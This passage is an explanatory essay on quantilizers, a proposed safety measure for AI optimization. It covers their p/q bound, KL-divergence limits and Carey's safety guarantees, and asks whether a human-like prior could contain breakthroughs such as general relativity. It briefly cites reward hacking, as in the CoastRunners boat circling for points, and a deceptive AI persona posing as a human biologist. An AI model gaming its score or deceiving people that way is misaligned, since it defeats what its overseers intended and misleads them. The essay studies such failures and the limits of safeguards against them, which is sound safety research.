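# Solutions outside the support of a human-like prior and the limits of quantilization

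## How a quantilizer selects, and why it cannot choose what has probability zero

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI decision-maker that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its possible actions. It needs a score to rank the actions and a base distribution that gives each action a probability before they are ranked. The base distribution is usually a model of what a person in the same position would do, which is called a human-like prior. The fraction, written q, sets how selective the system is. At q = 0.1 it draws from the top tenth of the base distribution, and at q = 0.01 it draws from the top hundredth.

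Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared at the 2016 AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected score, and it goes wrong when the score leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI's announcement of the paper gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it causes a crash. Milder failures have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking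 speed grew large legs and fell over.

A quantilizer with a human-like prior should rarely do such things, because people rarely do them. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that systems of this type are also less likely to find extraordinary and unconventional strategies, which lowers their benefits along with their risks. Some of what people hope to get from advanced AI is extraordinary, such as a physical theory nobody has thought of or a proof that generations of mathematicians missed. A quantilizer can make such a solution more likely if the human-like prior gives it a small probability, but no choice of q will help if that probability is zero. Which important solutions have nonzero probability is largely an empirical question, but we can calculate how much selection can raise a given base probability.

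### The selection rule

Under Carey's formal definition, a quantilizer ranks the actions from best score to worst and adds up their base probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. Each action before that point gets its base probability divided by q. The action at which the total crosses q gets the remaining probability, and every action ranked below it gets none.

Suppose a firm wants to cut a warehouse's heating bill and scores each plan by the money it saves in a year. The base distribution describes what facilities managers would do. The top row is a design that would work very well but that no manager would ever propose.

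| Plan | Yearly saving | Base probability | Chosen at q = 0.5 | Chosen at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design nobody would propose | $80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat pump | $45,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Roof insulation | $30,000 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Lower thermostat | $10,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| No change | $0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.5, the heat pump and the insulation, which together have probability 0.20 under the base distribution, both double in probability. The running total crosses 0.5 at the thermostat, which gets the remaining 0.60. At q = 0.1, the heat pump is ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and the insulation gets the rest. The expected saving rises from $11,600 under the base distribution to $19,200 at q = 0.5 and $36,000 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.04, the quantilizer always chooses the heat pump and saves $45,000. Lowering q further changes nothing,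 because the option in the top row has probability zero under the base distribution.

As q shrinks toward zero, a quantilizer settles on the best action in the support of the base distribution, which is the set of actions with more than zero probability. This is Carey's description, and it is more careful than the common shorthand, used in the GreaterWrong post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, that a quantilizer with q = 0 is simply a maximizer. A maximizer can also choose actions outside the support, and in the warehouse example its choice is worth $35,000 a year more than the quantilizer's.

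### The bound for a set of solutions

Carey proves that a quantilizer never chooses an action with probability greater than 1/q times its base probability. The rule divides the base probability of each action above the cut by q and gives actions below the cut probability zero, so both groups satisfy the bound. The action at the cut gets the remaining probability. That action and those above it together hold at least q of the base distribution, so the remainder cannot exceed the action's own base probability divided by q.

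Few tasks have only one acceptable answer. Let the solution set contain all the actions or texts that would solve the task, however worded, and let p be the probability of the whole set under the base distribution. Adding up Carey's bound over every member gives

chance that the quantilizer solves the task ≤ p / q.

However high an action's score, its chance of being selected is at most p/q. If p = 0, that chance is 0 for every positive q.

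A poor score can push the chance of success well below the bound. The quantilizer reaches p/q only if the score ranks the solutions above everything else and q is at least p. Suppose instead that some wrong answers, with total base probability r, score higher than the solutions. If q is smaller than r, the quantilizer draws only wrong answers. Its chance of success is highest when q equals r + p, which puts the cutoff just below the solutions. That chance is p/(r + p), so rarer solutions require a smaller r for the same chance of success. With p at one in a million and r at one in a thousand, it is about 0.1%.

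Selection can be measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely it makes an outcome. A quantilizer makes an outcome at most 1/q times as likely, so it applies at most log₂(1/q) bits. Ten bits is a factor of about 1,000, and twenty bits is a factor of about a million.

We have to use the probability of a set because the probability of a single item can be misleading. A written proof with 60 places where either of two phrasings works equally well has 2⁶⁰ versions, about a billion billion. If they are all equally likely, each version is about a billion billion times less probable than the full set of versions, so judging by the probability of one exact text would make the proof seem out of reach.

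If actions are continuous, such as steering-wheel angles, and the base distribution is a smooth curve over them, then every exact angle has probability zero, including the ones human drivers choose. The range from 12 to 13 degrees still has positive probability. A quantilizer therefore always selects an angle that had probability zero. This doesn't violate the bound, which requires that if the base distribution gives a whole set of angles probability zero, the quantilizer does too. A solution's "probability zero" must therefore mean that all the ways of carrying it out, taken together, have probability zero.

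### KL divergence and the price of a rare solution

The barrier at zero does not come from the quantilizer's sharp cut-off. Developers who train language models against a score commonly hold the model near its starting point with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, and they meet the same barrier. The measure starts from the density ratio, which is an outcome's probability under the chosen policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the outcomes that the chosen policy produces. With P for the policy and D for the base distribution,

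KL(P, D) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / D(a)].

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) defines the KL divergence of P from D as infinite whenever P gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under D. Any finite limit on KL divergence therefore rules out actions that have zero probability under D, just as a quantilizer does.

KL divergence also puts a price on solutions that are rare but possible. Suppose a policy is to land in the solution set with probability s, when the base distribution does so with probability p. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, says that discarding detail can only make two distributions look more alike. Discard everything about an outcome except whether it solves the task, and what remains is two weighted coins, one with chance s and the other with chance p. The divergence between the coins is therefore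 a floor for the divergence between the full distributions:

least KL = s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

A policy meets this floor exactly if it multiplies the probability of every solution by s/p and the probability of everything else by (1 − s)/(1 − p).

For a fixed s, the term s log(1/p) dominates the formula as p shrinks. It grows without limit, but slowly. The next table gives the number of bits needed for an even chance of success, s = 1/2.

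| Base probability p of the solution set | Largest q that allows an even chance | Bits of selection, log₂(1/q) | Least KL, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 2 in a thousand | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| one in a million | 2 in a million | 18.9 | 9.0 |
| one in a billion | 2 in a billion | 28.9 | 13.9 |
| one in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | 38.9 | 18.9 |
| 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

Suppose solutions have probability one in a million under the base distribution. A quantilizer that reaches them half the time has a KL divergence of 18.9 bits from the base distribution, and the policy with the lowest KL divergence that does so has about 9. The second policy is no gentler, because both raise the probability of a solution to one in two, a density ratio of 500,000. Any policy that reaches the solutions half the time must have a density ratio at least that large somewhere. The second policy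 has a lower KL divergence because it acts just as the base distribution would when it misses the solutions. Those outcomes are about half as likely as before, a log ratio of about −1 bit, and the average of 18.9 and −1 is about 9. When the quantilizer misses, it still draws from the top two millionths of the base distribution, so everything it produces has a density ratio of 500,000 and its average is 18.9 bits.

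A quantilizer limits the largest density ratio between its policy and the base distribution, while a limit on KL divergence bounds the average log ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) covers both measures in one family, the Rényi divergences, in which a number called the order sets how heavily extreme ratios count. Order 1 is KL divergence. Order infinity is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and it is never smaller than KL. The paper also shows that if a policy is just the base distribution D restricted to some set A, its divergence from D is −log D(A) at every order. A quantilizer whose cut does not split an action is a policy of this kind, and its set has probability q, so its divergence is log(1/q) on either measure.

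The choice of limit matters a great deal for very rare actions. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive an upper bound on the success rate s that, for a single set and in bits, is s ≤ (KL + 1)/log₂(1/p). With an allowance of 10 bits each, a quantilizer finds a one-in-a-million solution at most 0.1% of the time, while a policy under the KL limit can find it about 55% of the time. For a one-in-a-trillion solution, the figures are about one in a billion and 27%. Even for a solution with a probability of one in 10³⁰⁰, the KL limit allows success about 1% of the time. A modest KL limit therefore does little to prevent improbable behaviour, whether a breakthrough or a disaster, and rules it out completely only when its probability is exactly zero.

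*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses these measures in training objectives. The system maximizes its score minus a penalty for diverging from the base distribution. If the penalty is on the largest density ratio, the best policy is a quantilizer. If the penalty is on KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales so that the total is 1. The factor has no cap, so a high enough score can make a very improbable action nearly certain, but an action with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score.

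The post's example is a Sudoku puzzle that a person and an AI can both solve, though the AI cannot solve it the way a person would. An imitation of the person therefore fills in the grid plausibly but usually wrongly. A quantilizer built on this imitation will probably fail too, unless the penalty is very weak, because the base distribution rarely produces a correct grid. The KL version may well solve the puzzle, but not necessarily in a human way. People routinely find the correct solution, and it is rare under the base distribution only because the imitation is poor. Whenever a model of human behaviour gives something a low probability, the reason may be that the model is inaccurate.

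### Exact zero and probabilities too small to use

Sudoku grids of that sort are inside the support but still hard to get. The support is more sharply defined than practical reach, which covers the outcomes probable enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. The simplest way to build something like a quantilizer is Best-of-N, which draws many samples from the base distribution, scores them all and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of N samples is a solution is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. Best-of-N therefore obeys the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

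A model that gives an optimal response with probability p needs 1/p samples on average to produce one. After 1/p samples, the chance of having seen one is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3/p. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure how good a starting model is by averaging 1/p over the questions put to it, and they call this average the model's response coverage. Best-of-N needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this average, which a single question with p = 0 would make infinite. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further, describing the probability that a pre-trained model places on high-quality responses as both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N and later training to succeed.

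If drawing and scoring a sample costs one cent, a one-in-a-million solution costs about $10,000 to find, and a one-in-a-trillion solution costs about $10 billion. A machine that scored a billion samples a second would need more than thirty trillion years to find a one-in-10³⁰ solution. Each extra bit of selection doubles the cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore concludes that quantilizing may not compete with building a larger model and training it for longer.

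Smoothing, which gives some probability to outcomes that never occurred in the data, does little to help a quantilizer select them. Raising a solution's probability from zero to 10⁻³⁰ puts it in the support, but in practice the quantilizer still has almost no chance of selecting it.

It is also very hard to establish by observation that an action's probability is exactly zero. If an action fails to appear in 3,835 human demonstrations, its true probability could still be as high as about one in 1,300, since an action that common would be missing from a sample of that size one time in twenty. Only the structure of the base distribution can show that the probability is zero, for example if its list of permitted actions omits this one or if it assigns zero probability to unseen outcomes. Sampling can at most place the probability below some small number. That bound is often enough, because the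 effort needed to find a solution depends on how small its probability is and hardly at all on whether it is exactly zero.

The analysis above applies to a single round of selection from a fixed base distribution. A system that selects, builds on the result and selects again can reach solutions much further from that distribution, but its safety guarantee is weaker.

### What the guarantee covers

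Safety is the reason to accept these limits. Suppose actions have a cost that the score leaves out and that is never negative. Since the quantilizer multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q, it cannot multiply the expected cost by more than 1/q either. According to MIRI's announcement, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Nobody needs to know what the cost is or which actions carry it, as long as people acting normally incur little of it on average.

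Taylor also proved that no policy can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer while keeping its expected cost within 1/q times the base's for every possible cost function. Because this bound must hold even when only one action has a cost, the policy can give no action more than 1/q times its base probability. The expected score is then highest when the policy gives the best actions as much probability as this limit allows and gives the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does.

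A quantilizer's chance of success and the limit on its chance of catastrophe both scale with 1/q. Suppose the human-like prior gives a solution probability p and a catastrophe probability h. To solve the task with probability s, the quantilizer needs q no larger than p/s, and the guarantee then allows a catastrophe with probability up to s × h/p. With a one-in-a-million solution, a one-in-ten-million catastrophe and even odds of success, the cap is 5%. If the solution's probability is instead one in a hundred million, the cap is 500%, which rules out nothing. So the guarantee is useful only where human-like behaviour finds the solution much more often than it leads to disaster. That seems likely enough for an ordinary engineering problem but is far from obvious for a breakthrough. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that the very improbable texts a language model might produce include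 some written in the character of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human biologist.

According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary human actions tend to have either very good or very bad expected results. The good and bad results may cancel out in the base distribution but not after selection changes the mix of actions.

Carey proved theorems about this last worry. In Carey's framework, the true value of an action is the sum of an explicit reward, which the system can access, and an implicit reward, which it cannot. The human demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k, meaning that people's ordinary behaviour loses at most k on average in ways the explicit reward doesn't measure. If the implicit reward can never be positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. If the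 implicit reward can be as high as some number c, this lower bound drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, because selection may make some actions with high implicit reward less common.

The result depends on that upper limit. If implicit losses are limited but implicit gains are not, Carey shows that either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither is limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because any departure from human frequencies makes an action that could be terrible more common or one that could be wonderful less common.

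Carey's experiments fit the theory only loosely. They covered a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a score that rewarded the wrong thing. The quantilizers outperformed score-maximizing systems on true reward in all three. They were clearly better than plain imitation only for the robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey points out that these quantilizers learned from a finite set of demonstrations and had no access to the base distribution. For the robot, the top hundredth of 3,835 demonstrations is about 38 runs.

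By Carey's Theorem 6b, a policy that gives any weight to an action of base probability zero has no guaranteed lower limit on its performance. The proof assigns an implicit reward of −m to that action and zero to everything else. People never take the action, so their average implicit loss is zero and the demonstrations are k-adequate however large m is. The policy sometimes takes it and loses m each time, so its expected loss can be arbitrarily large.

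In the warehouse, a system might pick the unproposed design 1% of the time and the heat pump otherwise, which raises its expected saving from $45,000 to $45,350. If the design carries a hidden liability of $10 million, perhaps because it rots the roof, the true expected result is a loss of $54,650. The managers' record could not have ruled this out, because none of them ever built the design. The design may still be as good as its score, and the theorem does not show otherwise. But the reason for trusting a quantilizer was that people had, in effect, already tried the actions it might take, and that reason does not apply to this design.

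Carey's theorem also applies to some methods that look like sensible compromises. These methods add a reward for a high score to a reward for resembling human behaviour, then take the single action with the best total. In a continuous space, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the performance of these methods has no lower bound. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random from a set of actions that has positive probability.

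The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any method that reaches a solution of base probability zero, whether by search, training or a change to the base distribution. The case for such a method's safety has to rest on something else, such as testing the solution before use. For solutions of tiny but positive probability, the guarantee formally holds, but the bound can be enormous. If a policy gives 1% weight to an action with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰, its worst-case hidden loss from that action is 10²⁸ times k.

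## General relativity from the knowledge of 1911: would a human-like prior contain the next breakthrough?

Whether a quantilizer could do important work depends on p, the probability that its human-like prior gives to the solution set. Taylor left this open in 2015, asking how an organization might use a quantilizer or some other conservative agent to drastically reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. Other writers have argued that work on this scale takes ideas people would almost never have, or could not have at all. General relativity is a good test case for this argument because historians know in detail how Einstein reached the theory, and several groups have trained language models only on text from around that time or earlier.

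### The argument that imitation falls short

*Mild optimization*, a reference article about AI systems that do not push their objective to extremes, describes a quantilizer as behaving as if an adversary could make any initially improbable outcome terrible. It therefore avoids steering the future into a narrow range, even a very good one. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, such a system will fall short of them.

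*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the same reasoning to a language model that imitates people. A single sample is the work of a random good person, who is very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. Prompting for an extremely capable person raises the output to the best human level. Drawing many samples might produce the work of a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or the best insight a living biologist will ever have. All of these have low but nonzero probability under the base distribution.

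Carey has said that projects built on imitating human reasoning can basically produce only speed superintelligence, which thinks as people do but faster, and not quality superintelligence, which thinks better. In practice the two overlap, because many of the best human ideas took somebody years, and an imitation running a thousand times faster than a person does a century of work in about five weeks.

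Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, goes further in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, arguing that any act big enough to end the danger from AI, unless people could already carry it out today, would require the AI to learn things people don't know and make plans they couldn't make. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, medieval engineers could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it depends on physics that nobody had yet discovered. For them, p would have been effectively zero. But people invented the air conditioner some centuries later, so the example illustrates the limits of one period's knowledge and leaves open whether any solution is beyond people altogether.

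### What Einstein had to work with

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test for AI in February 2026. The test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can independently derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. The test would also show whether a prior built from the physics of 1911 gives usable probability to a theory that a person found four years later.

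In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the same episode to argue that language models cannot make such discoveries. In Zahavy's account, the work began in 1907, when Einstein realized while writing a review of special relativity that acceleration mimics gravity. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann then helped him express the idea in the mathematics of curved spaces. They found nearly the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. Correcting this mistake took two years. In November 1915 Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks, and the last contained the final equations.

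Zahavy stresses that the data gave little reason to seek a new theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy concludes that discovering general relativity required abduction (inventing a new explanation), and that language models are structurally incapable of it.

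This argument is stronger against a system that fits astronomical data than against an imitator of physicists, because physicists wrote about much more than anomalies. Einstein disliked the clash between electromagnetism, where influences spread through a field, and Newtonian gravity, which acts at a distance. Zahavy grants that an AI could plausibly notice this clash, and that proposing a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's equations is a deductive step. Zahavy holds that choosing the right axioms is out of reach. But Einstein had his insight about acceleration four years before the 1911 cutoff, and it was already in print, so a system trained on everything published by then would start with that axiom. It would still need to connect gravity with curvature and find the equations.

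Zahavy also thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions. Results from October 2026 support this. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day. The physicists grading it first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in their own solutions. The problems tested the use of known methods, so the results give little evidence about whether a model could choose the assumptions itself.

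*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It classes general relativity as a new framework, and its table has a question mark in place of AI discoveries of that kind. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. Reactions were mixed, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Because an expert and a model produced the approach together, it is weak evidence about what either would have proposed alone.

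Even if a human-like prior contained general relativity, a quantilizer would need a score that ranked it highly. A hidden planet, Vulcan, could also explain Mercury's drift if it had the right mass and orbit, and proposing one was much more ordinary than rebuilding space and time. A score that measured only agreement with known observations could rank such patches slightly above the new theory. In that case, if the patches had a total probability of one in a hundred and general relativity had one in a million, the quantilizer's chance of choosing general relativity would be at most about 0.01%. Adding simplicity to the score might not have helped in time because, as Zahavy notes, Einstein went through ugly and incorrect equations before he reached elegant ones.

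### Models trained on old text

To run Hassabis's test, researchers need to train a model from scratch on old text rather than tell a current one to forget the last century. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and then tried to get modern physics out of it. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, producing plausible period prose that showed little grasp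 of how the phenomena were connected.

We can't estimate p from this account because it doesn't give the number of attempts and successes. The prompts also helped by supplying the elevator, since choosing to think about it was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Hla's training wasn't purely imitative, either. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a sequence that ends with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. It also reports that the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900, which is why Hla built a stricter version.

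Two larger models have later cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test for the discovery of general relativity, but Levine and colleagues propose testing such models on later inventions, including the helicopter and Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

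Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on school science and historical events. The science scores below are for the base models on the easier half of a multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%. The recall figures are for chat versions where these exist, and use the more lenient of two marking rules.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | School science correct | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
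|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4% on the same science questions. Part of the gap arises because the test uses modern English and includes some science missing from these models' training data. But a model that misses almost two thirds of easy school questions was unlikely to derive general relativity, so its failure is very weak evidence about the physicists of its period. The low probability may come from poor imitation, as with the Sudoku solver.

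The texts are also a poor sample of what physicists had read. TypewriterLM's corpus is entirely English, and nearly 98% of it comes from one collection of digitized library books, while Royal Society papers make up 0.13%. Einstein wrote in German and relied on mathematics published largely in German and French. Poor transcription is a further problem. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.

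The last column of the table measures leakage, meaning knowledge from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues compiled 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable a description of each event was under each model. Improbability rose around each model's cutoff but stayed roughly flat for a modern model. They also asked the models to explain and date 1,744 of the events. TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both answers to serials that library records had dated by their first volume, so the filter missed later volumes. Talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

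Leakage of less than 1% is tolerable for many uses, but it could ruin the 1911 test, because one passage on curved spacetime might be enough. Scientific journals are long-running serials, so the filing error that Luo and colleagues found is especially likely to let in later physics. A modern editor's introduction to an old textbook could also let it in. A convincing test would require searching the training text for the theory itself, as well as sampling historical events.

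Levine and colleagues measured one way that models can go beyond their training text. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language created about sixty years after the cutoff, and asked for new programs, with 100 tries at each problem. The models improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was shown a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the inverse by changing a plus to a minus. So these models give some probability to things nobody had written by 1930, but so far only to things that are a very small step from what they have seen.

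Larger models may do better. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to match the model behind the original ChatGPT. If a clean model of that kind produced general relativity even once in a million samples, the theory would be shown to be in the support. If it failed in all million samples, p would probably be below about three in a million for that model, but a better imitation of the same physicists might still have a higher p.

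*Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test that is easier to run and uses ordinary research papers. A model receives the works a paper cites, with names removed and nothing from after a cutoff date, and proposes hypotheses. A separate model judges whether the paper's main idea is among them. The rate of matches is an estimate of p, but it probably overestimates how often someone would have the idea unprompted, because people who already had the idea chose the bibliography. A reading list for the 1915 theory would have put gravity next to the geometry of curved spaces, a connection that took Einstein five years to make.

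### Independent discovery

If several people make a discovery independently, the probability of a human making it can't have been tiny. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton reported in 1961 on 264 cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton argued that even discoveries credited to one person would often have had more discoverers if publication hadn't stopped the others from finishing.

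General relativity was nearly a double discovery of this kind. David Hilbert presented equations for gravity to the Göttingen academy on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein's final paper. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen that summer and was working from Einstein's ideas. In 1997 the historians Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, dated 6 December, did not contain the final equations in explicit form. Part of a page is missing, so some scholars still dispute this. Either way, Hilbert's work suggests that the last step had become fairly probable for someone who knew the earlier ones, but it is not evidence that a second person would have taken those earlier steps.

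Others might have reached general relativity later by another route. In lectures of 1962–63, Richard Feynman derived Einstein's equations by starting from a hypothetical particle that carries gravity, without assuming curved space. Feynman knew the answer in advance, so this doesn't prove that particle physicists would have found it unaided, but it suggests that the solution set contained more paths than the one Einstein took.

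Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of multiple discovery in 1963. A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The number of hands that land on a given apple follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 1, so the chance of exactly k hands is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 1, about 37% of the apples are reached by no hand, 37% by one, 18% by two and 8% by three or more. If discoveries follow the same distribution, a generation misses 37% of the discoveries available to it, and 42% of those it makes have more than one discoverer. Dean Keith Simonton later fitted Poisson distributions to historical lists of multiple discoveries and found means near one.

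Merton's counts of 179 doubles and 51 triples allow a rough check. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to doubles is λ/3, so these counts give λ ≈ 0.85 and imply that 43% of available discoveries went unmade. The same λ predicts about 11 discoveries with four discoverers, 2 with five and fewer than one with six, but Merton counted 17, 6 and 8. The excess suggests that λ varies, with some discoveries much more likely to be made than others. Variation also raises the share that nobody finds. If half of all discoveries had λ = 0.1 and half had λ = 1.9, the mean would still be 1, but 53% would go unmade.

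Every apple in Price's model is within reach, so the 37% that the first crowd missed does not measure what lies beyond human ability. A second crowd would pick 63% of those apples. Nor can we use the model to estimate how many apples are out of reach, because adding a million apples with λ = 0 would not change the numbers of singles, doubles and triples. Longer historical lists would not reveal what people would never find either, because a person made every discovery on them, so each had some human probability.

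They are also weak evidence about how improbable the rarest human discoveries were. Under the Poisson model, 58% of the discoveries that somebody made would have a single discoverer if λ = 1, and 95% would if λ = 0.1. A single discoverer therefore only slightly favors a small λ over a large one. Almost any version of the twentieth century might have produced general relativity by 1930, but it is also possible that most versions would have missed it for generations.

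Evidence of solutions beyond human reach would have to come from elsewhere, such as the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 after people had worked on them for decades. Even those decades of failure would only put an upper limit on p.

### One physicist's day or twenty years of physics

Those decades of work by many people are a very different base distribution from one person's attempt, so a discovery that is hopeless for one person can be likely for a generation of researchers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* uses a single attempt as the base when it calls quantum chemistry out of reach for a random good person, while Price's model describes a whole generation.

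Suppose that 1,000 physicists could have worked on gravity for twenty years from 1911, and that on average one of them would have found general relativity. Each had a chance of about one in a thousand. At 250 working days a year, the group had five million working days, with an average of one discovery among them. For each of three bases, the next table gives the selection that a quantilizer with a perfect score would need for an even chance of success.

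| One sample from the base | p | Largest q for an even chance | Bits of selection | Average work until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physicist for a day | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 21.3 | 20,000 physicist-years |
| One physicist for 20 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 20,000 physicist-years |
| 1,000 physicists for 20 years | 63% | no selection needed | 0 | 31,600 physicist-years |

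The larger bases need less selection, but each sample takes more work to produce. The total work stays about the same or rises, because some runs of the whole group contain the discovery twice.

The first row is too generous, though, because it counts days on which somebody finished a theory after years of preparation. Someone starting from nothing would have to do all the work in one day. Zahavy lists seven physical requirements that Einstein had settled on by 1913. Suppose, for illustration, that each takes a separate insight, and that the chance of having the next one is one in 300 each day. A person who keeps notes would need 2,100 working days on average, or a little over eight years, which is roughly what Einstein took. The chance of having all seven insights in a single day is one in 300⁷, or about one in 200 million billion. Selecting for that from one-day samples would take about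 57 bits, which is more than any budget would allow. A base distribution of long careers, in which insights accumulate, would reach the same theory easily.

A designer who wants p to be large should therefore choose a base that covers long stretches of work. But the safety guarantee is relative to that base, so the base's ordinary behaviour must be something we are willing to accept. One physicist's working day nearly always is. A base covering everything people did in the twenty years from 1911 would include the theory of general relativity, but also the First World War. Restricting the base to physicists at their desks removes most of the danger, but a very long imitation of a research community may still do things that none of its members would do in a day.

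A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests moving the base distribution gradually. Developers would repeatedly ask the model for the work of a pretty good biologist and train it on the results, so that the work it produced in response to that request improved over time. The post's author replies that a continuous path might lead from the median human to a very dangerous model. After enough rounds, the base distribution would no longer describe anything people had done.

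Language models don't exactly match any row of the table. Their training text consists largely of finished work, such as papers that took years to write. A model that imitates such a paper has to produce the result in one pass, without the abandoned drafts and failed calculations that led the author to it, so it may assign the paper a far lower probability than the scientific community had of eventually writing it.

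## A language model as the base distribution: every text has some probability, often too little to use

How improbable a new result can be under a language model depends on how the model produces text, one token at a time. At each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

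P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 10, 5 and 0, the exponentials are about 22,026, 148 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 99.3%, 0.67% and about one in 22,000. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability.

The sampling program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability, but that many correct answers are still too improbable to sample in practice.

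### Exceptions to positive probability

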